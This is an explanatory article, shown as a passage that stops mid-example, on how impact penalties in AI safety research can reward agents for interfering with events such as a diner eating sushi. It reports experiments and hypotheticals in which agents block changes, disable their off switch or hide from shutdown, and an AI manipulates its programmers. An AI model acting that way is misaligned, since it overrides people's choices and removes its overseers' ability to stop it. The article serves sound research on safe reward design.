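# Interference incentives: how impact penalties can reward an AI agent for stopping events that would have happened anyway

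## What is an impact penalty, and what does it compare the world with?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has departed from some reference state. It is meant to keep the agent from breaking, moving or using up things unrelated to its job. AI safety researchers have worked on such penalties since the early 2010s. If the reference state is badly chosen, the agent can lower its penalty by stopping events it had no part in, for instance by taking a dish off a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant before a customer can eat it. The agent then has an interference incentive. How this incentive arises depends on what the penalty compares and how it turns the comparison into a number.

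### What a task reward leaves out

The agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, which means they receive a number (the reward) after each action and adjust their behaviour to collect as much reward as they can. The designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns this number. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the direct route is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

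A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment gives all the others zero value, so an agent that optimises it will sacrifice any of them for a tiny gain on the task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test environments for safety problems, calls listing constraints explicitly labour-intensive and brittle. McCarthy and Hayes described an earlier form of this difficulty in 1969 as the "frame problem", in which a logical description of an action has to specify what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, point out that a designer who wants to rule out side effects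 faces the same open-ended list.

Impact penalties discourage change in general, instead of relying on a list of specific things to avoid. The reasoning is that people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its surroundings. Designers usually get the first part roughly right. The second has to cover everything else, and a penalty on large changes only coarsely approximates it. The approximation is worse when the status quo is bad, and it can penalize side effects that are harmless or even welcome.

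The task itself also requires some changes. Victoria Krakovna defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that the agent's objective does not require (Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*). Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so the broken eggs are an intended effect. Both events are irreversible and destroy something fragile, so a rule based only on damage would treat them the same.

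### The penalised reward

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, a full description of everything that matters. The agent takes an action $a_t$ according to its policy (its rule for choosing actions) and receives the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent maximises its total discounted reward, in which a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. One available action is the noop, which does nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) stipulates that the noop has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

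One could simply forbid certain changes. A constraint that the agent must always be able to get back to the starting state would save the vase, but it would also rule out the omelette, however much the designer wanted one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore make the agent pay for impact instead. At each step it receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state the penalty compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between them as a number, and $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

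The formula contains no list of intended effects, so it penalizes breaking the eggs just as it penalizes breaking the vase. The two cases differ only in how much reward the robot gains by breaking something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 2 points of reward by walking around the vase, that an omelette earns 50, and that either kind of breakage adds a total of 0.5 to the deviation. With $\beta = 10$ the penalty for either breakage is 5 points, which is more than the 2 points saved by walking through the vase but less than the 50 earned by the omelette. The robot therefore spares the vase and makes the omelette. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty is half a point, and the robot walks through the vase. With $\beta = 200$ the penalty is 100 points, and the robot never touches the eggs. Any value between 4 and 100 gives the desired behaviour in both cases, but such a range may not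 exist. If the robot lost more reward by walking around the vase than it earned from the omelette, no single $\beta$ would work.

Setting $\beta$ is therefore a practical problem. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden performance function, which encoded what the designer really wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalties in a test environment, but a designer who had such a function for the real world would hardly need a penalty. Their 2020 paper on future tasks uses the highest $\beta$ at which the agent still completes its task, a rule that is easier to apply outside test environments.

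### The reference state

The idea of penalizing an AI system for its impact predates this formula. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, posted an informal version, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, in 2012. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) developed it further in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, usually cited as 2017. They gave the system a utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its active goal, $R$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is a scaling factor. They kept $u$ bounded and $R$ unbounded so that no gain on the goal could outweigh unlimited impact.

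Their reference was the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined a start signal that passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of interrupting it. Call the arrival of the signal $X$ and its failure to arrive $\neg X$. One of their proposals then describes each possible world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and sets

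$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The penalty is the largest change that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any such combination of values. Only the number and variety of the variables matter, and these should make it hard for a powerful system to reshape the world without disturbing many of them.

Amodei and colleagues introduced the idea to mainstream machine learning in 2016 as an "impact regularizer". They considered penalizing the distance between the present state and the initial one, but called this very naive because the agent would then resist changes from any source. They suggested comparing the present course with what would happen under a passive policy instead. They also noted that passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is taking a fairly drastic action.

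What Krakovna and colleagues added in their work on relative reachability was a clean separation between the baseline state and the deviation measure. A designer can choose each independently, and a bad incentive can come from either. The literature has settled on three baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The initial inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start.
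- The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing instead of its last action.

Both inaction baselines require a baseline policy, which defines what the agent does when it does "nothing". Most researchers use a policy that takes the noop at every step. The initial inaction baseline is close to the one Armstrong and Levinstein used, but Lindner and colleagues point out that they differ slightly, because a robot that stands still in a room can affect what other people do there, while one that was never switched on may not. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still considers the same three baselines and chooses the stepwise one, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes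 this literature by its penalties on deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### Turning a difference into a number

An obvious way to measure impact is by the distance between descriptions of the current state and the baseline state, but Amodei and colleagues warned that the result then depends on how the states are described. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant feature of the room or as a source of endless change. Commonly used measures avoid this problem by comparing what the agent could still bring about from each state.

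They start from reachability. For two states $x$ and $y$,

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. A state that the agent already occupies has reachability 1. A state three steps away has $0.99^3 \approx 0.97$ if $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and a state that the agent can never get to has 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ (undiscounted reachability) the number of steps drops out, and $R(x;y)$ is just the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$.

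Unreachability, the simplest measure, is the difficulty of getting from the current state back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t).$$

The undiscounted version penalizes only irreversible changes, while the discounted version also gives a small penalty for reversible ones. The measure reaches its maximum of 1 at the first irreversible step and stays there, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. So when a task requires an irreversible change, such as cracking an egg for an omelette, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

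Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. It compares the two states by how well the agent can reach every state from each of them:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states and $|S|$ is the number of states. The penalty is the average, over all states, of the reachability lost relative to the baseline.

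An appendix to their paper gives a small example. A room contains two vases, and the agent can break either, but nobody can mend them. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are four states. The entries below are undiscounted reachabilities, which are 1 if the agent can get from the state on the left to the state at the top and 0 if it cannot.

| From \ to | Both intact | Only vase 1 broken | Only vase 2 broken | Both broken |
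|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only vase 2 broken | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Say the agent has broken vase 1 and the baseline is the room with both vases intact. Comparing the first two rows, the agent has lost access to two of the four states, "both intact" and "only vase 2 broken", so

$$d_{RR} = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 + 0 + 1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

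If the baseline is instead a room in which vase 2 has broken and vase 1 has not, the agent has lost only one state, "only vase 2 broken", and the penalty falls to $\tfrac{1}{4}$. With discounting, the first result becomes $\tfrac{1}{4}(1 + \gamma_r)$, or 0.4975 for $\gamma_r = 0.99$, and the second stays at $\tfrac{1}{4}$. By the same table, the penalty is $\tfrac{3}{4}$ for an agent that has broken both vases when the baseline has both intact. The unreachability penalty is 1 in all three cases.

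The measure counts every state equally, so losing the ability to reach a state nobody cares about is penalized as much as losing the ability to reach one that matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that weights learned from human feedback could correct this. They also concede that computing the exact sum is infeasible for anything much larger than a toy grid, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other.

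Attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli built on relative reachability, replaces the list of states with a set $\mathcal{G}$ of other goals, each a reward function $g$ that the agent might have had to pursue:

$$d_{AU}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big|V_g(s'_t) - V_g(s_t)\big|, \qquad V_g(s) = \max_\pi \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma_r^k\, g(s^\pi_k).$$

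$V_g(s)$ is the highest discounted reward the agent could collect for goal $g$ starting from state $s$, and $s^\pi_k$ is the state it reaches after $k$ steps of policy $\pi$. The penalty is the average change in $V_g$ across the goals. These goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one too. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough in small grid environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later needed only one in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*).

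The formula above is the version that Krakovna and colleagues use. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli wrote theirs without naming a baseline state, as a comparison between an action $a$ and the noop $\varnothing$ in the same state:

$$r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best discounted total for goal $i$ after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The weight $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$, and the denominator makes the penalty independent of the units in which the goals count reward. The denominator also sets an upper limit on useful values of $\lambda$. In the paper's test environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, after which it can pursue no other, so every $Q_i(s,a)$ is zero and the fraction equals 1. Reaching a goal worth 1 then gives a net reward of $1 - \lambda$. This is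 negative when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the agent never reaches the goal.

Relative reachability, as defined above, counts only losses, while attainable utility counts both losses and gains. Krakovna and colleagues call the first kind of penalty truncated, because $\max(\cdot, 0)$ removes the gains, and the second absolute. Either measure can take either form. If only vase 1 is broken in the two-vase room and only vase 2 is broken in the baseline, the truncated reachability penalty is $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The absolute penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}$, because it also counts the state "only vase 1 broken", which the agent can now reach but could not have reached from the baseline.

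Turner and colleagues defend penalizing an agent for gaining options with the case of an agent that people are about to switch off. If it does nothing, it can pursue no goal at all, so hiding from them raises its attainable utility above the baseline. A truncated penalty, which ignores gains, would not discourage it from hiding. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues with the initial inaction baseline, agents with truncated versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled their off switch, while agents with the absolute versions did not. However, an absolute penalty also discourages the agent from making improvements that people would want.

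## Why does a penalty measured from the starting state reward taking the sushi away?

The starting state is the easiest baseline to supply, because a designer only has to record the world once, when the agent begins. Inaction baselines need a prediction of what would have happened without the agent, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the environment to make that prediction. The starting-state baseline works well as long as only the agent changes anything, but in a restaurant the diners change things too, by eating, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to stop them.

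### The Sushi environment

To isolate this behaviour, Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person at the end eats the sushi if it arrives. If the agent steps into the square with the dish, the dish comes off the belt. The agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it walks through the sushi or around it. The desired route goes left and then down, and leaves the dish alone.

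Since the two routes are equally long, they earn the same task reward, and the agent's choice depends on the penalty. Suppose the penalty is relative reachability with the starting-state baseline, in which the dish is uneaten. The belt carries the dish to the end, where the person eats it. After that, the agent can't reach any state that contains an uneaten dish. Relative reachability averages such losses regardless of who caused them, so the agent is penalised when the person eats the sushi, just as it would be for throwing the dish on the floor.

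If the agent instead takes the dish off the belt by stepping through it, the sushi stays intact, and states with an uneaten dish can still be reached. The penalty is lower, so a reward-maximising agent takes the dish. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues trained with this penalty took it.

### A model with three states

A smaller model makes it possible to calculate how much the agent gains. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from the published experiments. It has three states:

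- **B**: the dish is on the belt.
- **O**: the agent has set the dish aside and can put it back.
- **E**: the diner has eaten the dish, which is permanent.

Doing nothing in B leads to E in one step, and taking the dish leads to O. Doing nothing in O leaves the state unchanged, and putting the dish back leads to B. No action leads out of E. With a reachability discount of $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachabilities are as follows.

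| From \ to | B | O | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| O | 0.99 | 1 | 0.9801 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Without discounting, every entry above zero becomes 1. The baseline is B throughout, because B is where the agent started. For undiscounted relative reachability, the two possible outcomes cost

$$d_{RR}(E; B) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 1 + 0) = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad d_{RR}(O; B) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0 + 0 + 0) = 0.$$

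Letting the diner eat costs two thirds of a unit of deviation, and taking the dish away costs nothing. Discounting barely changes this:

$$d_{RR}(E; B) = \tfrac{1}{3}(1 + 0.99 + 0) \approx 0.663, \qquad d_{RR}(O; B) = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.01 + 0 + 0.0099) \approx 0.007.$$

The small penalty for taking the dish reflects the extra step the agent needs to get the dish back onto the belt. Counting gained options as well as lost ones (the absolute version) doesn't help, because the undiscounted penalties are still $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and 0. Attainable utility has the same problem, since a missing dish lowers the best possible score on every goal that involves an intact dish.

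Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent can never restore its exact starting state in the real gridworld. A plain unreachability penalty therefore stays at its maximum of 1 on every route and gives the agent no reason to interfere. In the three-state model, the agent can put the dish back, so the same penalty would be 1 for letting the meal happen and 0 for taking the dish, and the agent would interfere under that measure too.

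### How the gain grows

The agent pays the penalty at every step, so the meal keeps costing it reward for as long as the episode lasts. If the penalty applies for $n$ steps from the moment of the meal, an agent that takes the dish saves

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\beta\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\beta\,\frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma}.$$

With undiscounted reachability and a reward discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, the savings in points of task reward are:

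| Steps with a penalty | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 42 | 423 |
| Without end | 6.7 | 67 | 667 |

In the Sushi environment the agent loses no reward by interfering, so any positive $\beta$ makes interference the better choice. Where interfering does lose reward, a longer episode can make up for the loss. If the agent had to give up 5 points to reach the dish, then with $\beta = 1$ it would come out ahead after eight steps. If an agent with $\beta = 10$ had to choose between the dish and the goal square, which is worth 50 points in the experiments, it would do better to take the dish if the penalty lasted ten steps. In the gridworld itself the penalty adds up over only a few steps, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

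The designer can't fix this by tuning $\beta$. The robot walks around the vase only if $\beta$ is above 4, and at $\beta = 4$ taking the sushi is already worth 2.7 points per step. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the reason to interfere, but it weakens the protection of the vase by the same factor. The deviation is $\tfrac{2}{3}$ whether the agent destroys the dish or the diner eats it, so no value of $\beta$ makes the penalty treat the two differently.

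### Melting, growing and other people's work

The same incentive arises whenever a permanent change would happen without the agent and the agent can prevent it at a lower penalty than the change would bring. Ice melting, fruit rotting, a seedling growing into a tree, a builder pouring concrete, and a colleague cutting up sheet metal to make a part all put the starting state out of reach. A household robot with a starting-state penalty would have a reason to put the ice in the freezer, and also to hide the metal, because the penalty is the same whether or not people welcome the change. The agent also gains from delaying a change it can't fully prevent. In the three-state model, each step by which it delays the meal reduces its penalty by $\tfrac{2}{3}\beta$.

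How the agent prevents a change depends on the deviation measure. Suppose that the agent could keep the sushi from the diner only by throwing it in the bin for good. Under relative reachability, the binned dish and the eaten dish both receive a penalty of $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so the agent gains nothing by binning it. Relative reachability rewards the agent for preserving things, but a measure based on distance between descriptions can reward it for breaking them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) reports an example with a toy train. A robot had to reach a purple door in a room where a train ran along a track, and it could break the train by stepping on it. The room was described by a list of features, including one for each possible location of the train and one for whether it was broken. A robot penalized for distance from the initial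 features broke the train immediately, which kept its location fixed. If each location feature is 1 when the train is there and 0 otherwise, a moving train differs from the initial description in two features on most steps, while a train broken at its starting point differs in one.

The train also shows that a distance measure can give the agent a reason to interfere with reversible changes. The train would have returned to its starting point by itself.

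The flaw does not show up in a world where only the agent causes change. If the agent does nothing, the world stays in its starting state and the penalty is zero. A deviation can't be negative, so the agent can't improve its score on the penalty alone by acting to protect the starting state. The starting-state baseline and the initial inaction baseline are the same in such a world. Krakovna and colleagues note this of their Box environment, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and nothing else moves. A designer who tests a penalty only on vases and boxes will see it prevent accidents but won't see how it affects the agent's behavior around other people.

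### Early warnings

The earliest dated statement of the problem appears to be the 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues against penalising distance from the initial state. They discussed it in one sentence, without a model or experiment. Armstrong's 2012 proposal had already avoided a fixed reference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, discussed a related danger in *low impact*, an undated page on the website Arbital. He warns that a naive measure of impact might be lowest in an outcome nobody wants, such as an AI freezing all matter in the universe into stasis. He calls the general problem "stasis incentives". In his other examples, the AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. These examples involve a comparison with inaction, whereas the sushi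 problem comes from using the fixed starting state as the reference. They also assume an AI far more powerful than a gridworld agent.

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, took up Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. One problem they listed was when an agent should prevent a person from harming herself. Asimov's clause about inaction requires a robot to intervene, but only to prevent harm. A starting-state penalty amounts to a similar duty to prevent every lasting change, harmful or not.

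### Rewards for being able to go back

Several methods that their designers don't call impact penalties share this flaw to some degree. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise a task without a person resetting the scene after every attempt. They trained a forward policy to attempt the task and, alongside it, a reset policy that earns reward for states that are likely at the start of an episode. Before each of the forward policy's actions takes effect, the algorithm checks the reset policy's expected return after that action. If the value is below a threshold, the algorithm cancels the action and hands control to the reset policy (an "early abort"). If the reset policy fails several times in a row, the algorithm requests a hard reset, in which a person restores the scene.

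The method reduced hard resets, as intended. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78 percent. A simulated arm trained with the method to push a puck reached the same final reward as with standard training, with half the hard resets.

All the permanent changes in these experiments come from the robot's own movements, such as knocking the puck out of its workspace or running off a cliff. The experiments therefore do not test interference, and the case for it rests on reasoning. Krakovna and colleagues count such methods among those with a starting-state baseline and conclude that they produce interference for the same reason. In the three-state model, if the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value that the algorithm looks up is the probability that a reset will succeed. From B, that probability is 0 after doing nothing, because the diner eats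 the dish, and 1 after taking the dish. With a threshold of 0.4, the algorithm would block doing nothing, which is harmless, and allow taking the dish, which is interference.

In one way this threshold is worse than a penalty. A large enough task reward can outweigh a penalty of $\beta \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}$, but no task reward lets the agent go below the threshold. The method was designed for a robot practising alone at a bench, which should put the bench back as it was. The problem would arise if someone used the method in a shared room.

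### Preferences read off the initial state

Shah and colleagues treat the starting state as evidence about what people want. If a person, Alice, has been acting in a room for a while and all its vases are still intact, she probably cares about vases. Their algorithm assumes that Alice acted for $T$ steps before the robot arrived, in pursuit of a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most likely, and adds them to the weights the designer specified:

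$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta\, \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere in changing environments because it uses the starting state as its baseline. In the toy train example, however, the robot left the train running and avoided stepping on it, which counts against the simplest version of that prediction. The algorithm gave no weight to any particular train location because the train moves whatever Alice wants, so a preference about its location would not help explain the observed state.

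It could do this because the algorithm had a correct model of how the room behaves on its own, which Shah and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. They also say that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping the world close to $s_0$. For the sushi, the outcome would probably depend on what the robot assumes about the past. If it assumes that the dish left the kitchen a moment ago, it would learn nothing from the dish being uneaten, because that would be true whatever Alice wanted. If it wrongly assumes that the dish has been within Alice's reach for a long time, the uneaten dish looks like her choice, and the robot has a reason to protect it. Shah and colleagues describe the same effect with vases. The longer the robot assumes Alice has left a vase unbroken, the stronger the evidence that she cares about it.

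Sometimes an agent is right to infer that it should stop an event. In another environment from Shah and colleagues, a train stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. When the robot arrived, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery even when its specified task was only to stand at the purple door. The distance penalty and relative reachability both treated using the battery as a side effect and failed this version. Shah and colleagues are unsure that such initiative is desirable, since the robot may carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

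### Rewards for keeping options open

Empowerment measures an agent's control over its surroundings. It is defined as the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, which in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Researchers often use it as a reward in itself, and Amodei and colleagues report that agents that maximise it learn to avoid walls and pick up keys. In the three-state model, an agent looking one step ahead can bring about two outcomes from either B or O, so its empowerment in those states is one bit. From E it can bring about only one outcome, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore keeps the dish from the diner.

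This happens although empowerment involves no reference state at all. The explanation is that a fixed reference contributes very little to relative reachability in the first place. If every state is reachable from the start, the undiscounted penalty reduces to

$$d_{RR}(s; s_0) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of states reachable from } s}{|S|},$$

so minimising it means maximising the number of reachable states. Both rewards measure how many options the agent has, without subtracting the options it would have lost anyway. Empowerment goes further in one respect, because the agent also gains by acquiring options that it did not have at the start.

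Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible side effects, but they could not see how to define a version that does not reward interference. They considered penalising the agent only for a drop in empowerment relative to a baseline. That would miss some damage, because an agent that replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, and so receive no penalty for destroying the sushi.

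In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues found the flaw in their own method, which gave the agent an extra reward for staying able to do tasks it might be set later. Once the dish is eaten, the agent can't do any future task that needs it, so in the three-state model with one possible task per state, it can do all three tasks from O but only one from E. They proved for a small example that the basic form of this reward favours interference under most distributions of future tasks.

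## When is there an interference incentive, and how does comparing with inaction remove it?

For some years, researchers relied on examples to explain interference. Victoria Krakovna recalled on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that for a while she could only point to the sushi belt and say that interference looked like that. Other researchers used the Sushi environment in their own work and did not always interpret it as she had intended. The 2020 paper on future tasks gives a definition that lets a designer calculate whether a particular penalty rewards interference in a particular environment.

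### The definition

Krakovna and colleagues start from a baseline policy $\pi'$, which represents what happens by default, such as taking the noop at every step. They assume that the agent should depart from the default only to complete its task, and they call a departure for any other purpose interference. An agent without a task should then have no reason to depart, so they remove the task reward and look at which behaviour the remaining reward favours. The remaining reward is the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, which is whatever the designer has added to the task reward. An impact penalty is an auxiliary reward that is never positive.

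The test goes as follows:

1. Set the task reward to zero in every state.
2. For each policy $\pi$, calculate the expected discounted total of the auxiliary reward from the initial state $s_0$, which Krakovna and colleagues call the no-reward value:

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right].$$

3. Compare the results with the value of the baseline policy. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ has $W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$.

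In the three-state model of the sushi belt, the dish is on the belt (B), the agent has set it aside (O), or the diner has eaten it (E). With the starting-state baseline and undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is zero in B and O and $\tfrac{2}{3}\beta$ per step in E. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent that does nothing is in E from the next step onwards, so

$$W_{\pi'}(B) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\beta\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = -\tfrac{2}{3}\beta \cdot 9 = -6\beta.$$

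An agent that takes the dish and then stands still has a value of 0. Since 0 is more than $-6\beta$, there is an interference incentive. The agent would give up as much as $6\beta$ of discounted task reward to keep the dish from the diner.

The definition applies to any auxiliary reward, whether or not it contains a reference state. Empowerment, for example, gives one bit per step in B and O and nothing in E. Doing nothing earns 1 bit in total and taking the dish earns 10, so empowerment has an interference incentive too. The starting-state penalty has no interference incentive in a room where only the agent causes change.

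Passing the test doesn't mean much by itself. If the designer adds no auxiliary reward, every policy has a value of zero and none beats the default, but the agent will still walk through the vase. The unreachability penalty passes in the Sushi gridworld for a similar reason, since it is always at its maximum there and all policies tie. Krakovna said on AXRP that this was an artifact of the gridworld and that she would have expected such a penalty to make the agent take the sushi. In the three-state model, the same penalty gives $-9\beta$ for doing nothing and 0 for taking the dish. Passing in one environment is therefore weak evidence that a penalty will pass in another.

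### What the result depends on

The choice of baseline policy alone can determine whether there is an interference incentive. Suppose the restaurant's robot normally clears dishes off the belt, and the designer uses this routine as $\pi'$. In the three-state model, the default now has a value of 0, the highest possible, so the starting-state penalty has no interference incentive, even though the penalty and the belt are unchanged.

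Krakovna and colleagues say that the baseline policy should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful. Doing nothing can lead to a bad outcome, but that outcome is not a side effect of the agent, because the agent did not cause it. Krakovna and colleagues take the baseline policy as given and leave choosing it to future work. In a gridworld, the noop action is an obvious candidate. Doing nothing is harder to define elsewhere. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, nobody ever switches the AI on, which is awkward to express as a policy for an agent that has no noop. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, suggests treating a particular output, such as an empty string, as doing nothing.

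Even a well-defined noop can be a poor default. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe a car on a winding road, where taking the noop at any point leads to a crash. With the noop as the default, any auxiliary reward that favours staying on the road has an interference incentive by definition, although nobody would object to the steering. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that this policy is hard to define without reference to the task.

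The definition also applies only to the initial state. In the three-state model with a starting-state penalty, an agent that begins in O can avoid a penalty by doing nothing, and an agent that begins in E can't change anything. The incentive appears only for an agent that begins in B, when the meal is about to happen. A designer therefore has to test starting points at which something is about to change. Even then, the test covers only the default path from the start, so it does not detect an incentive that arises after the agent has left that path to do its job.

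Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a problem with leaving the task out of the definition. The definition specifies which policy must be best when there is no task, but it does not rank the other policies. Suppose an auxiliary reward has a total value of 0 for standing still, $-2$ for walking to the goal around the sushi, and $-1$ for walking through it. There is no interference incentive, since standing still is best. With an added task reward of 50 for reaching the goal, standing still earns 0, the route around the sushi earns 48, and the route through it earns 49, so the agent takes the dish.

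Krakovna agreed that this was a gap and said hers was only a "candidate definition". A fuller definition would have to compare the different routes to the goal with what happens to the dish by default. She had not got far with that, because it requires going into the details of each task.

### A reward for tasks that may come later

Krakovna and colleagues applied the definition to their own auxiliary reward, which they derived from the idea that side effects matter because people will want to do other things in the same place afterwards. A broken vase matters if someone wants to put flowers in it for a dinner party, but not if no one will ever use the room again.

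They model this as a sequence of two tasks. The agent knows the current one. The future task is unknown, and it starts in whatever state the agent leaves behind, because nobody resets the environment in between. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one goal state $g_i$, which earns a reward of 1. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy needs to get from $s$ to $g_i$, the value of that task from state $s$ is

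$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

This is the same quantity as discounted reachability. Such simple tasks cover more than they may seem to. For example, an agent that has left two vases intact can also do a task that needs both.

The future-task reward is based on the average of these values over a distribution $F$ of possible tasks, in which task $i$ has probability $F(i)$:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim F}\big[V_i(s)\big].$$

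$D(s)$ is 1 if the state ends the current task and $1-\gamma$ if it does not. This factor comes from a common interpretation of the discount, in which the current task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. At each step, the agent therefore receives the value of the future tasks multiplied by the probability that they begin now. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the goal, so $F(i) = 1/|S|$. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the formula would reduce to a reward for reversibility.

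### The two-state example

The smallest world where this reward goes wrong has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Action $a$ leads from $x_0$ to $x_1$, action $b$ stays in $x_0$, and there is no way back from $x_1$. The baseline policy always takes $a$. In the restaurant example, the dish is uneaten in $x_0$ and eaten in $x_1$, $a$ is standing aside, and $b$ is holding the belt still.

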